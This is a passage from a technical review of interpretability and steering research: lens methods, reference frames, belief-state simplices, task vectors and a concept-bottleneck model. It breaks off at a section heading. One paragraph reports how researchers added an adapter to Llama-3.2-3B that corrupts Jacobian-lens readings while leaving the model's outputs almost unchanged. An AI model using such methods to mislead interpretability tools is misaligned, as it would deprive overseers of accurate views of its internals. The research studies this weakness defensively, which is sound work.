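| Readout of "mother", (0.83, 0.55) | −1.9 | +3.1 | +4.4 |
| Basis vector of "mother", (0.20, 0.98) | +0.4 | +1.6 | +0.2 |

The readout of "mother" raises "friend" more than "mother" because the layers amplify any movement to the right, and "friend" lies furthest to the right. The basis vector moves the hidden state mostly upwards, so it raises "mother" more slowly but has little effect on the other two words.

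Yao and colleagues' distinction between probes and steering vectors applies here, with the readout as the probe. The formula for s_out is very close to the causal inner product's conversion, Cov(γ)⁻¹u. Its matrix differs only in overall scale and in being computed without subtracting the mean from the γ's. The same four researchers had introduced this output basis in *Vocabulary-Defined Semantics* (2024), deriving it from the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix. Their later work kept the reference points fixed. *SemRF* (2026) measures the hidden states of all layers against one set of anchors, and *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) proposes a way to train models so that the embedding and unembedding stay consistent with each other as pseudo-inverses. *Lexical Reference Frames* keeps the fixed basis only at the two ends of the network.

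In real models, the basis vectors behaved as the example suggests. At each layer, Gu and colleagues moved each of 64 hidden states by a tenth of its length, once for each of 64 intended tokens, and checked which token's logit rose most. With the basis vector, it was the intended token 98% of the time in SmolLM3 and 100% in OLMo3, compared with 56% and 79% with the readout.

### The limit on any fixed direction

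How well could a lens do if someone chose its directions perfectly? Take one token's readouts b₁, b₂, …, b_m in m different texts, each rescaled to length 1. A lens has to use a single direction r for all of them. If r also has length 1, its average cosine similarity with the readouts is

(1/m) Σ r·bᵢ = r·b̄ ≤ ‖b̄‖

where b̄ is the average of the readouts. The squared length of b̄ is the average dot product over all pairs of readouts, including each readout with itself. As the number of texts grows, the self-pairs stop mattering and this average approaches κ, the mean cosine similarity between the token's readouts in different texts. Gu and colleagues call κ the coherence. So

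average cosine similarity ≤ √κ

and the best possible choice, which points along b̄, reaches this limit.

Halfway through the network, √κ was 0.30 in SmolLM3 and 0.35 in OLMo3. κ is therefore about 0.09 and 0.12, so a token's readouts in two different texts are typically 83° to 85° apart. More training data for the lens would not help, because the limit comes from the model.

However, the bound concerns only directions, and a lens trained to match the model's output could still predict that output well. A cosine similarity of 0.3 is also far above the roughly 0.02 typical of unrelated directions. Swaps along fixed J-lens directions changed many of Claude's answers, so a direction can be far from the local optimum and still steer the model.

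### How much attention to keep

Reading a hidden state through all the remaining layers produces the model's own output, whichever layer the state comes from, so it reveals nothing about that layer. Gu and colleagues therefore leave out some of the attention between positions, and number their reference frames by how many rounds of that attention they keep.

At order 0, the hidden state passes through the remaining layers without receiving anything from other positions. The method replaces each attention output with a typical one, which a linear regression predicts from the input to that attention layer. The researchers fitted these regressions on 256 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia.

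At order 1, the position attends to earlier positions as usual, but those positions advance by the order-0 method and can't exchange information with one another. In "He is my", information can pass directly from "He" to "my" above the chosen layer. At order 2, it can also pass from "He" to "is" and then to "my". Each further order adds one more step, and order ∞ is the complete model. If n layers or fewer remain, order n is exact.

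The next table gives averages over all inner layers. Divergence is the KL divergence from the model's output to the reading, and agreement is how often the two have the same top token.

| Method | Divergence, SmolLM3 | Divergence, OLMo3 | Agreement, SmolLM3 | Agreement, OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 29.06 | 5.66 | 4% | 15% |
| J-lens | 7.51 | 6.19 | 14% | 13% |
| Order 0 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 64% | 64% |
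| Order 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 86% | 86% |
| Order 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 92% | 93% |

Most of the improvement comes from order 0, which uses no more of the surrounding text than a lens does. On this measure, the frames therefore do better mainly because they use the real remaining layers, which a lens replaces with a single matrix. Context adds less, and most of what it adds comes from one round of attention. In texts of 1,024 tokens, where there is more attention to leave out, the divergence at order 1 rose only to 0.25 and 0.18.

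Gu and colleagues left the tuned lens out of the comparison because its training minimises this same divergence. That training would probably have made it the strongest competitor.

Halfway through both networks, the order-1 readouts had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the exact ones, far above the limit for a lens. The similarity was lower in the first layers, where most of the omitted attention still lies ahead.

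In one of their examples, OLMo3 continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian" at 29% and "Times" at 22%. The researchers checked every fourth layer. The order-1 reading was "Times" at layer 12 and "Guardian" from layer 16, whereas the J-lens reached "Guardian" at layer 20 and the logit lens at layer 24. The order-1 reading at layer 16 includes the work of layers 17 to 32, so it shows what those layers can produce from the hidden state, which may not yet contain the answer itself. Even at the embedding layer, where the vectors contain only the input tokens, the order-1 reading matched the model's top token about 40% of the time.

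The gap between inner layers and the output grows during training. At the earliest checkpoints, readouts halfway through the network were much closer to those at the last layer than they were later in training. The logit lens also got worse, with its divergence rising from 4.82 to 29.06 in SmolLM3 and from 2.32 to 5.66 in OLMo3. The divergence for order 1 was at most about 0.16 at both the start and end of training.

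### Moving the runner-up past the favourite

Gu and colleagues tested steering by moving a single hidden state to try to make the model's second most likely next token overtake the most likely one. Each method supplied a direction for each of the two tokens, and the researchers moved the hidden state along the difference between those directions. They increased the size of the move from 1% to 100% of the hidden state's length and stopped at the first step that flipped the prediction. They call a flip clean if the distribution over the other tokens had changed by less than 0.1 nats at that point (KL divergence measured with natural logarithms). Each cell gives SmolLM3 first, then OLMo3.

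| Direction | Predictions flipped | Change in other tokens (nats) | Clean flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 69%, 81% | 0.20, 0.22 | 49%, 57% |
| J-lens | 78%, 79% | 0.37, 0.32 | 49%, 51% |
| Exact readout | 95%, 97% | 0.22, 0.19 | 63%, 67% |
| Exact basis | 90%, 97% | 0.11, 0.06 | 73%, 85% |
| Order-1 basis | 89%, 95% | 0.12, 0.07 | 71%, 82% |

Replacing the J-lens's averaged direction with the readout for this text raises clean flips by 14 to 16 percentage points. Converting that readout into a vector of the exact basis adds another 10 to 18 points. The second gain is better evidence for the theory, because both directions come from the same Jacobian at the same hidden state and only the conversion differs. The test doesn't show how a lens would do with a similar conversion.

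This kind of steering is also easy because the runner-up is the token that needs the smallest push, the researchers recalculated the direction for every hidden state, and they looked only at the next token. Making a model more truthful requires a change that lasts for hundreds of tokens and applies to unseen texts. The experiment did not test a difference-of-means direction, the usual choice for that purpose.

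Another experiment shows how quickly first-order estimates become inaccurate. Gu and colleagues removed what one layer had written at one position, ran the rest of the model and measured the change in the predicted token's centred logit. Estimates from the exact readout correlated with the real change at only 0.62 and 0.68. Running the order-1 frame with and without the layer's contribution raised the correlations to 0.88 and 0.90. The readout was fairly accurate for attention's contributions but less accurate for those of feed-forward networks, which caused more nonlinear responses in later layers.

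### When distance is misleading

Studies of the shape that hidden states form often treat nearby states as similar. To test whether nearby states also have similar effects on the model's output, Gu and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one position with one from another position at the same layer and measured how much the output changed. They did this for nearly 8,000 pairs per layer.

For cosine distance, the rank correlation between distance and the size of the change was 0.27 in SmolLM3 and 0.28 in OLMo3. It was at most 0.13 for straight-line distance, whitened straight-line distance and geodesic distance, which follows the curve of the cloud. Differences between J-lens readings did no better than cosine distance, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.24, while differences between order-1 readings reached 0.94 and 0.95.

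That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the order-1 frame runs each hidden state through nearly the same computation as the test. The low correlations are more informative, but they come from arbitrary pairs of hidden states, so distance could still be meaningful among the values of a single concept.

This seems to happen because hidden states vary mostly along directions that the later layers hardly respond to. The 64 directions of greatest variance, measured either around one hidden state or across the whole cloud, contained only a small share of a readout's squared length. That share was at most a few times the share for a random direction.

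*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports a related pattern in 18 models. Guda uses the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict as the anchor at every layer. In a LessWrong post, Guda puts the angle between this vector and the main axes of variance at 84° to 87°. A random direction in such a large space would typically be about 89° from any one axis, so the predicted token's vector is slightly more aligned with these axes than chance, but still close to perpendicular.

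Guda then removes the part of each hidden state along the anchor and sorts the remaining directions into groups by how much the hidden states vary along them between prompts. The first group has a handful of directions, the second somewhat more, and the remainder thousands. To see what each group does, Guda rotates the hidden state within one group at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the network, which scrambles the direction but preserves the length.

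Scrambling the first group changed the first token for 64% of prompts, and 42.3% of the answers became a different kind of response. After the second group was scrambled, models usually wrote the same first several tokens as before, then changed the content but kept the framing. Only 8.8% of these answers became a different kind of response. Scrambling 12 random directions left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average.

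It isn't clear how much of this depends on the anchor. The first group contains the directions of greatest variance, so scrambling it may simply disturb the hidden state more. On one geometric measure, how tightly prompts cluster locally, sorting by variance without an anchor recovered 46% to 80% of the pattern, depending on the prompts. The scrambling experiments didn't include this control. Repeating them with another token's vector as the anchor would help settle the question.

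### Why the Jacobian lens averages

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* explains that the J-lens shows what a hidden state tends to make the model output across contexts, which can differ from what that state leads to in one context. The J-lens therefore looks poor when judged by its agreement with the model's current prediction.

For the spider question, the order-∞ reading is "8" at every layer, because at that order the reading is always the model's output. A method that matches the output perfectly therefore can't show "spider". The lower orders might, but Gu and colleagues didn't test them on unstated intermediate concepts.

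*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. In four open models, the average's singular values were visibly different from those of the individual Jacobians. For instance, telling a model that today is opposite day should change the effect of many concepts, and an average over ordinary texts can't reflect that.

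Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, compared the averaged Jacobian with the exact one for the text. They multiplied hidden states by each, then looked for a known target concept in the resulting list of words. The table gives the concept's median best rank (1 is best), first with the averaged Jacobian and then with the exact one.

| Kind of prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
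|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 5, 45 | 15, 74 | 16, 18 |
| Multilingual prompts | 6, 53 | 9, 89 | 3, 23 |
| Misspelled words | 65.5, 194.5 | 14.5, 353 | 2, 98.5 |
| Arithmetic | 35, 1 | 7, 1 | 7, 3 |

The exact Jacobian matched the output of all three models more closely, with a KL divergence of 3.3 to 6.8 nats compared with 4.7 to 10.4. But it was worse at finding the target concept in every kind of prompt shown except arithmetic. So a method can match a model's prediction more closely even though it is worse at revealing the steps towards it.

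This is only indirect evidence about the frames, which carry the hidden state itself through the later layers. Gu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10 and 0.02) between the product of a hidden state and its own readout and the token's centred logit. That product measures how the logit responds when the hidden state changes length, and the normalisation steps cancel most of that response.

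Gradient-based readings can also be tampered with, because gradients overlap little with the directions in which hidden states vary. Training constrains the model where hidden states occur, and much less in the space around them. Mackey and colleagues found that the J-lens gets much of its information from that surrounding space, and they used this to change its readings. They added a small adapter to Llama-3.2-3B and gave the model a sentence ending in "fruit flies like a banana". In the J-lens reading, "banana" fell to rank 83 and the unrelated word "toaster" rose to first place. The model's most likely continuation stayed the same, and its predictions barely changed (a KL divergence of about 0.0006). Mackey and colleagues expect any gradient-based method to share this vulnerability unless it can be confined to the directions in which hidden states vary, but their attempts to confine the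 J-lens in this way made it much worse.

The two approaches also differ in how much computation they need. Gu and colleagues computed the J-lens from 100 prompts. This took 18 times as long as calibrating the frames and reading all 64 test passages at orders 0 to 2 in SmolLM3, and 44 times as long in OLMo3. Once the lens exists, however, reading a hidden state takes one matrix product, while the order-1 frame needs the equivalent of about 33 runs of OLMo3 to read every layer of one text. By their formula, the lens requires less total computation after roughly 12,000 texts.

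Steering with basis vectors takes even more computation. Finding each direction took 30 rounds of a numerical solver, each with one forward and one backward pass through the remaining layers. Wang and colleagues report a similar amount of computation for FishBack, a few hundred partial forward passes per case in models with 8 billion parameters. A J-lens direction or a difference of means can be stored once and added to every hidden state with almost no computation, whereas a basis vector must be recalculated for each new token the model writes.

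## Simplices in the residual stream and steering by mixing their corners

Steering towards a word changes how much of one thing a hidden state contains, but a model often has to assign probabilities to several explanations of a text at once, such as three possible speakers. Three probabilities that sum to 1 are the barycentric coordinates of a point in a triangle. Every point inside this triangle stands for a particular mix of probabilities, whereas in the simplices of word categories only the corners and the steps between them had a meaning. A researcher can steer the model by moving the hidden state to the point for a different mix.

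### A belief as a point in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose correct probabilities they could calculate exactly. Their main example is a hidden Markov process called Mess3. It has three states, which an observer can't see. At each step it emits a token (A, B or C) and either changes state or stays in the same one. For tokens A and B, the table gives the probability of emitting that token and ending up in each state. The figures for C follow the same pattern.

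| Current state | A, then 1 | A, then 2 | A, then 3 | B, then 1 | B, then 2 | B, then 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

An observer who knows these figures can keep a running belief η, a list of the probabilities of the three states. After each token x, the observer updates it by

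η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where T(x) is the three-by-three block of the table for that token. Before any token arrives, η is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the first token is A. The entry for state 1 becomes (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425)/3 = 0.283, and the other two become 0.025 each. Dividing by their sum gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

Now suppose the second token is B. The entry for state 2 is

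0.85 × 0.0425 + 0.075 × 0.765 + 0.075 × 0.0425 = 0.0967

and the entries for states 1 and 3 are 0.0579 and 0.0085. Rescaling gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). To draw these beliefs, put the corners of a triangle at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866) and average them with the three probabilities as weights.

| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Position in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | (0.50, 0.29) |
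| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | (0.11, 0.06) |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | (0.62, 0.05) |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 | (0.38, 0.05) |

The order of the tokens matters because the process may change state between them. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller triangle inside it, and repeating this over all possible sequences produces a fractal pattern of points.

### Finding the triangle in a transformer

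The transformer had four layers and 64-dimensional hidden states, and it saw only the tokens. Shai and colleagues ran it on every possible input, calculated the correct belief b at each position, and fitted a linear regression from the hidden state to the belief:

b ≈ Wh + c

Applied to the last layer's hidden states, this map reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so a flexible fit can't produce the fractal by itself.

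The triangle might still only represent the model's next-token prediction. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, so the next-token probabilities determine the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. This process has five states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

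The model represented these beliefs differently. The distances between their representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Distinguishing the beliefs is useful even though training rewards only next-token prediction, because two beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token may lead to different predictions for the one after it.

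But this second simplex appeared only when the researchers joined the hidden states of all the layers into one long vector, which also gave the regression several times as many coordinates. A simplex spread over the whole network is awkward to steer because there is no single hidden state to move. The experiments included no interventions, so they show that a belief can be read from the hidden states but not that the model uses it. A model also doesn't need a linear code for this task, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

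### Three tasks and three corners

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, did steer along a simplex. The unknown in their experiments stays fixed for the whole sequence, and the transformer has to work out which of three tasks produced the tokens. They used three kinds of task:

- Dice: each task is a six-sided die with its own biases, and the tokens are the rolls.
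- Linear regression: each task is a list of six weights, and the sequence alternates between inputs and noisy outputs calculated with those weights.
- Markov chains: each task is a table of probabilities for which of six tokens follows which.

They propose that the hidden state at each position is approximately

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

Here μ is the average hidden state at that position, ν depends only on the current token, and the θ's are the task vectors. θ₁ is the average hidden state late in sequences from task 1, minus the average over all three tasks, so a task vector is a difference of means with three groups instead of two. The three vectors sum to zero and form the corners of a triangle around the origin. The weights β are non-negative and sum to 1.

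Their main claim is that the weights match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each task given the tokens so far. Suppose three dice, all equally likely initially, show a six with probability 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. They roll two sixes in a row with probability 1/36, 9/36 and 4/36, so after two sixes the posterior is 7%, 64% and 29%. The best prediction mixes the dice with these weights, giving a 42.9% chance of a six on the next roll. If the claim is right, the hidden state should lie at the point in the triangle with weights 0.07, 0.64 and 0.29.

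To find the weights, the researchers projected each hidden state onto the plane of the task vectors and moved any point that fell outside the triangle to the nearest point inside. The weights followed the posterior closely for all three kinds of task. In the Markov model, at the fourth of its six layers, a regression predicting the posterior from the weights had an R² of 0.98 on held-out data, compared with 0.16 when they replaced the task vectors with random vectors of the same length. The match also held when they did not move the points that fell outside the triangle.

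The triangle doesn't depend on the task labels either. Yan and colleagues removed the effect of the current token, took the main directions of variation and used a clustering algorithm to divide the hidden states into three groups. Each group contained sequences from only one task, and the group averages worked as well as those computed from the task labels.

The decomposition breaks down near the output for regression and Markov chains. In the last two layers of the Markov model, it explained only 60% and 52% of the variance, because the task's effect there depends heavily on the current token. Adding the model's own logits to the regression accounted for nearly all of this discrepancy. The last layers apparently turn the separate task and token parts into a next-token prediction, so the middle layers are the better place to steer.

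### Replacing the mixture

The intervention sets the hidden state's position in the triangle and leaves everything else alone:

h′ = μ + α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + α₃θ₃ + (I − P)(h − μ)

P projects onto the plane of the task vectors, so (I − P)(h − μ) is the part of the hidden state outside that plane. The α's are the chosen weights. Unlike h + αv, this method replaces the part of the hidden state inside the plane, so the result doesn't depend on which task had the most weight before.

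It also predicts exact output probabilities. If the researcher sets the weights of the three dice to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the model should give a six a probability of 0.5/6 + 0.1/2 + 0.4/3 = 26.7%, whatever the earlier rolls were. Yan and colleagues drew the weights at random and compared the steered output with the mixture those weights imply.

| Tasks | Measure of error | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
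| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Linear regression | root mean square error | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The unsteered model is an easy baseline to beat, since the random target is unrelated to the text in its context. A harder baseline is a rule that uses only the task with the largest weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, this rule predicts a six with probability 16.7% instead of 26.7%. The researchers calculated the rule's predictions from the true probabilities, so the trained model's errors don't affect them.

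The rule did well only near the corners, where one task has nearly all the weight. Its error grew sharply towards the middle of the triangle, while the steered model's error stayed low throughout. Steering the Markov model all the way to the corner with the largest weight gave an average divergence from the target mixture of 0.092, compared with 0.062 for steering it to the mixture itself. These averages are fairly close, so the evidence that the model blends tasks comes mainly from the interior of the triangle.

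To test whether steering would also work with any three points in the right plane, Yan and colleagues repeated the Markov experiment with the corners in the wrong places.

| Corners | KL divergence from the target mixture |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.062 |
| Rotated by 30° within the plane | 0.075 |
| Rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two corners swapped | 0.143 |
| All three in the wrong place | 0.198 |
| Unsteered | 0.233 |

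The error rises steadily as the corners move away from their tasks, which is good evidence that each corner represents a particular task. Even the worst arrangement gives a lower error than no steering, probably because the unsteered model usually puts most of its probability on one task, while a wrong mixture still spreads it over more than one.

### Tasks outside the triangle

Mixing corners can only produce mixtures of tasks that have their own corners. To test unfamiliar tasks, the researchers trained models in which three main tasks supplied 90% of the sequences and up to 1,024 minor tasks supplied the rest. Models trained with few minor tasks treated a new task as a blend of the training tasks, while those trained with many learned to make predictions on new tasks from running statistics, such as how often each face of the die had come up.

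The models with many minor tasks stored these two kinds of information in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Yan and colleagues removed each subspace from the middle layers and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost. Each cell gives the losses for dice, regression and Markov chains, in that order. A loss above 100% means the model did worse than it would have without context.

| Part removed | Main tasks | New tasks |
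|---|---|---|
| Plane of the task vectors | 211%, 84%, 132% | 12%, −1%, 13% |
| Learned subspace outside the plane | 4%, 3%, 2% | 96%, 85%, 100% |

The angle alone is weak evidence in 128 dimensions, but removing the same number of random directions reduced performance by only 2% to 3%. The angle also changed during training. In the Markov model, the directions that mattered for new tasks at first overlapped with the task plane five to nine times as much as expected by chance, and this overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new tasks.

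Adding tasks seems to matter mainly because it leaves less data for each one. When the researchers held each minor task's share of the training data constant, the model kept relying on known tasks at every task count they could test this way.

### A model that remembers every bracket

The simplex summarises everything the model has read, but some texts can't be summarised so briefly. Yan and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of 20 brackets, balanced as in (()()), with the brackets scattered in order among random tokens. Each distinct string is a separate task.

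For dice and Markov chains, the task and the current token together explain almost all of the variance in the hidden state late in the sequence. For brackets, even the task and the last three brackets often aren't enough, and they left nearly 100% of the variance unexplained at positions where a bracket has to match one much earlier. The full list of brackets so far explained about 97% of the variance, while the number of brackets still open explained at most 42%. A probe on the last layer identified with 98.6% accuracy which of 35 possible sequences of seven brackets the model had read.

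So the task vectors that the theory defines don't exist here, although averaging the hidden states for each string would still produce vectors that look like them. The simplex reappeared for Markov chains in which the next token depends on several previous ones, as long as the analysis took all of those tokens into account, so a long memory alone doesn't cause the problem. In the bracket strings, any earlier bracket can matter, so no fixed number of previous tokens is always enough.

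### Twelve pretrained models

Ordinary language models face a similar problem when a prompt shows examples of a task, such as pairs of English and French words, without naming it. Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks that included translation, antonyms and past tenses. They calculated a task vector for each task from the hidden states at the end of prompts with 20 examples.

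The task vectors explained the hidden states best 41% to 71% of the way through the networks. In a test with five tasks, the largest weight was on the correct task 18% to 32% of the time after one example (close to the 20% expected by chance), at least 97% of the time after four, and always after 20. For unnatural variants of the tasks, such as answers spelled backwards, the hidden states stayed mostly outside the space of the task vectors, except in Gemma-3-4B. In that model, the task vectors also explained much of the hidden states for these variants and for ordinary prose.

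After 20 examples, the average weight on the correct task was 0.94 to 0.96. High weights are expected, because each corner is the average hidden state for prompts of the same kind, and new prompts of that kind should land near it. A high weight on the correct task also doesn't show that the model can do the task. Llama-3-8B identified every prompt correctly by this test, but its median accuracy on the first token of the answer was only 8%.

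A test with personas gives a better view of the inside of the triangle. The prompts listed first-person statements typical of psychopathy, an interest in science or agreeableness, and asked for another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on psychopathy rose slowly as statements of that kind accumulated:

| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

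When the researchers mixed 32 statements from two personas, the weight on psychopathy was almost proportional to its share of the statements (a correlation of 0.985). This result fits an average of the statements at least as well as it fits a posterior. A posterior would normally shift sharply towards the majority persona unless each statement was weak evidence. The test can't determine which explanation is right, because nobody knows the correct posterior for a real persona. In a separate version with yes-or-no questions, the weights correlated strongly with the model's answers (0.92).

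Yan and colleagues didn't steer any of the pretrained models, so replacing the mixture has been shown to work only in small transformers trained on artificial data. The evidence from larger models is observational.

### Looking for simplices in ordinary text

With dice or personas, the researcher knows in advance what the corners should be. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B without choosing any concepts beforehand.

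The search started with the 16,384 features (directions) that a sparse autoencoder had learned for layer 20. An algorithm sorted them into 512 groups, and separately into 768, so that the features in each group lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace. For each group, Levinson added up the features' contributions to the hidden states on web text and fitted a simplex to the resulting points using AANet, a small neural network that describes each point as a mixture of a few extreme ones. Thirteen groups looked enough like a triangle or tetrahedron to test further. As a control, Levinson divided the features into random groups of the same sizes and kept the three that passed the same geometric screening.

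On an artificial model trained on five processes at once, three of them versions of Mess3, the method found a separate group for each process. The groups predicted the correct beliefs with an average R² of 0.61.

A simplex can appear even if the model isn't mixing anything. Suppose one feature responds to formal text, another to casual text and a third to technical text. A triangle fits the three regions they cover well, even though each feature works independently. Levinson calls this tiling. If the model is mixing, all the coordinates together should predict its next token better than any one feature does.

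To test this, Levinson used the coordinates to predict the log-probabilities of 50 tokens and compared these predictions with those from the best single feature. Three of the 13 groups passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two groups passed both tests, so five passed at least one. None of the three random groups passed either test.

That result is encouraging, but it rests on only three controls. If five of the 16 groups had passed at random, all three controls would still have failed about 29% of the time. The coordinates also have an advantage because they combine up to 26 features, while the alternative uses one at a time. Levinson acknowledges that the group with the strongest result may combine several unrelated distinctions.

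To test steering, Levinson had a language model describe each corner. Levinson then pushed Gemma's hidden state from one corner towards another, and a second model judged whether the new text fitted the target description. The score is the share of texts judged to fit. Eight of the 13 groups had corners clear enough for this test, and they scored from 0.118 to 0.419. The random groups scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358. Only the highest-scoring of the eight groups beat all three, so a score in this range is weak evidence about whether the simplex is real.

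That group was also the only one with both a significant predictive advantage and a positive steering score. The judge couldn't reliably recognise the corners of the other four groups that passed the prediction test, so those groups never received a steering score. The lack of overlap between the two tests is therefore partly due to labelling problems.

The successful group, Levinson's best candidate, has six features, and its corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. Steering between the third-person and first-person corners worked 67% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other. The second-person corner is doubtful, because the judge recognised its unsteered texts only 7% of the time and most of the examples near any corner were near this one. The coordinates also had no advantage over the best single feature inside the triangle, where their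 average R² was −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the feature. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, found that their best evidence for blending came from the interior.

### Simplices built into the network

Instead of searching for simplices, an engineer can design a network that has them. Lavoie and colleagues introduced simplicial embeddings in 2023, and Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, applied them to reinforcement learning. The method divides a layer's output into L groups of V numbers and applies a softmax within each group:

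z̃(ℓ, v) = exp(z(ℓ, v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(ℓ, v′)/τ)

The sum runs over the V numbers in group ℓ. Each group becomes a point in a simplex with V corners, and the whole code is a list of L such points. The temperature τ controls how close they are to the corners. Take two groups of three numbers:

| Group | Before the softmax | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) |
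| 2 | (0, 1, 3) | (0.042, 0.114, 0.844) | (0.002, 0.018, 0.980) |

Lowering the temperature τ pushes both points towards their nearest corner. As τ approaches zero, each group turns into a choice of one option out of three. Unlike a hard choice, the formula remains differentiable, so ordinary training still works.

In principle, such a code is easy to edit. At τ = 1, replacing (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) with (0, 1, 0) switches the first group to its second option without changing the second group. If the next step is a linear layer, its output changes by W₁ × (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090), where W₁ contains the weights applied to the first group, and the second group's contribution stays the same. An intermediate choice such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) is also valid. Unlike a large steering vector, the edit can't push the group to an extreme value. But the formula doesn't guarantee that any group corresponds to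 a human concept, and later nonlinear layers can combine the groups, so an edit may still have side effects.

The benefits reported so far concern learning. According to Obando-Ceron and colleagues, earlier vision work showed that simplicial embeddings made training more stable and improved generalisation, especially with few labels or when a network transfers to a new task. In their own image experiment, they reshuffled the labels every 20 epochs, which made an ordinary network's features less diverse. Simplicial embeddings reduced this loss of diversity.

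They then added the embeddings to reinforcement-learning agents, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. The critic's targets keep changing as the actor improves, much like the reshuffled labels. On five tasks with simulated humanoid robots, agents with two groups of 64 numbers learned faster and reached higher scores. The gains were larger when the researchers changed the actor or both parts than when they changed only the critic. Better learning doesn't show that editing one group would have a predictable effect, which is what matters for steering.

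### Concepts that don't compete

In a softmax, raising one option lowers the others. That suits a choice between three dice, but a text can be about both law and medicine without being less about either. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, has a built-in concept module without this constraint. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in masked tokens within a block instead of always predicting the next one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the module splits the last hidden state into three parts just before the unembedding matrix:

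h = k + u + ε

The vector k is a weighted sum of learned directions for named concepts. The team built a library of more than 33,000 such concepts by automatically labelling the training text. The vector u is a similar sum for concepts without names, and ε is the remainder. Each weight comes from its own sigmoid, so it lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the other weights. Two concepts can therefore both have a weight of 0.9, and the possible weights form a cube instead of a simplex.

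A token's logit splits the same way, into k·γ + u·γ + ε·γ. The split is exact for any choice of k and u, because ε makes up the difference. It is useful only if ε contributes little, so training randomly drops ε to reduce the model's reliance on it.

To steer, Madsen and colleagues rescale a concept's direction to length 1 and add a multiple of it to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. They set the multiple separately for each concept so that its largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. They calculate this effect using only the unembedding matrix, so the actual change can differ, as with any intervention at an inner layer.

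Suppressing a concept takes an extra step. In the three-word model, let the concept's direction be (1, 0). Its dot products with "father", "mother" and "friend" are −1, 1 and 2, so subtracting it from λ changes their logits by +1, −1 and −2. The subtraction promotes "father", which merely points the other way. Madsen and colleagues saw the same effect when they suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing and the model began to favour unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They therefore also push the hidden state away from the concept, but at the output they subtract only the positive effects:

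new logit = old logit − s × max(0, e·γ)

where e is the concept's direction and s the strength. With s = 1, this output step changes the three logits by 0, −1 and −2. "Father" no longer gains, but "friend" still loses more than "mother", because the correction can't distinguish a word that expresses the concept from one that happens to point the same way.

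## Days of the week and other concepts that lie on curves

A simplex suits unordered alternatives, such as three dice, but days, ages and counts have an order. In many models, the hidden states for these concepts lie along a curve, with neighbouring values next to each other. Steering in a straight line from one value to another can move the hidden state off this curve, so several groups have tried steering along it instead.

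### Circles for days and months

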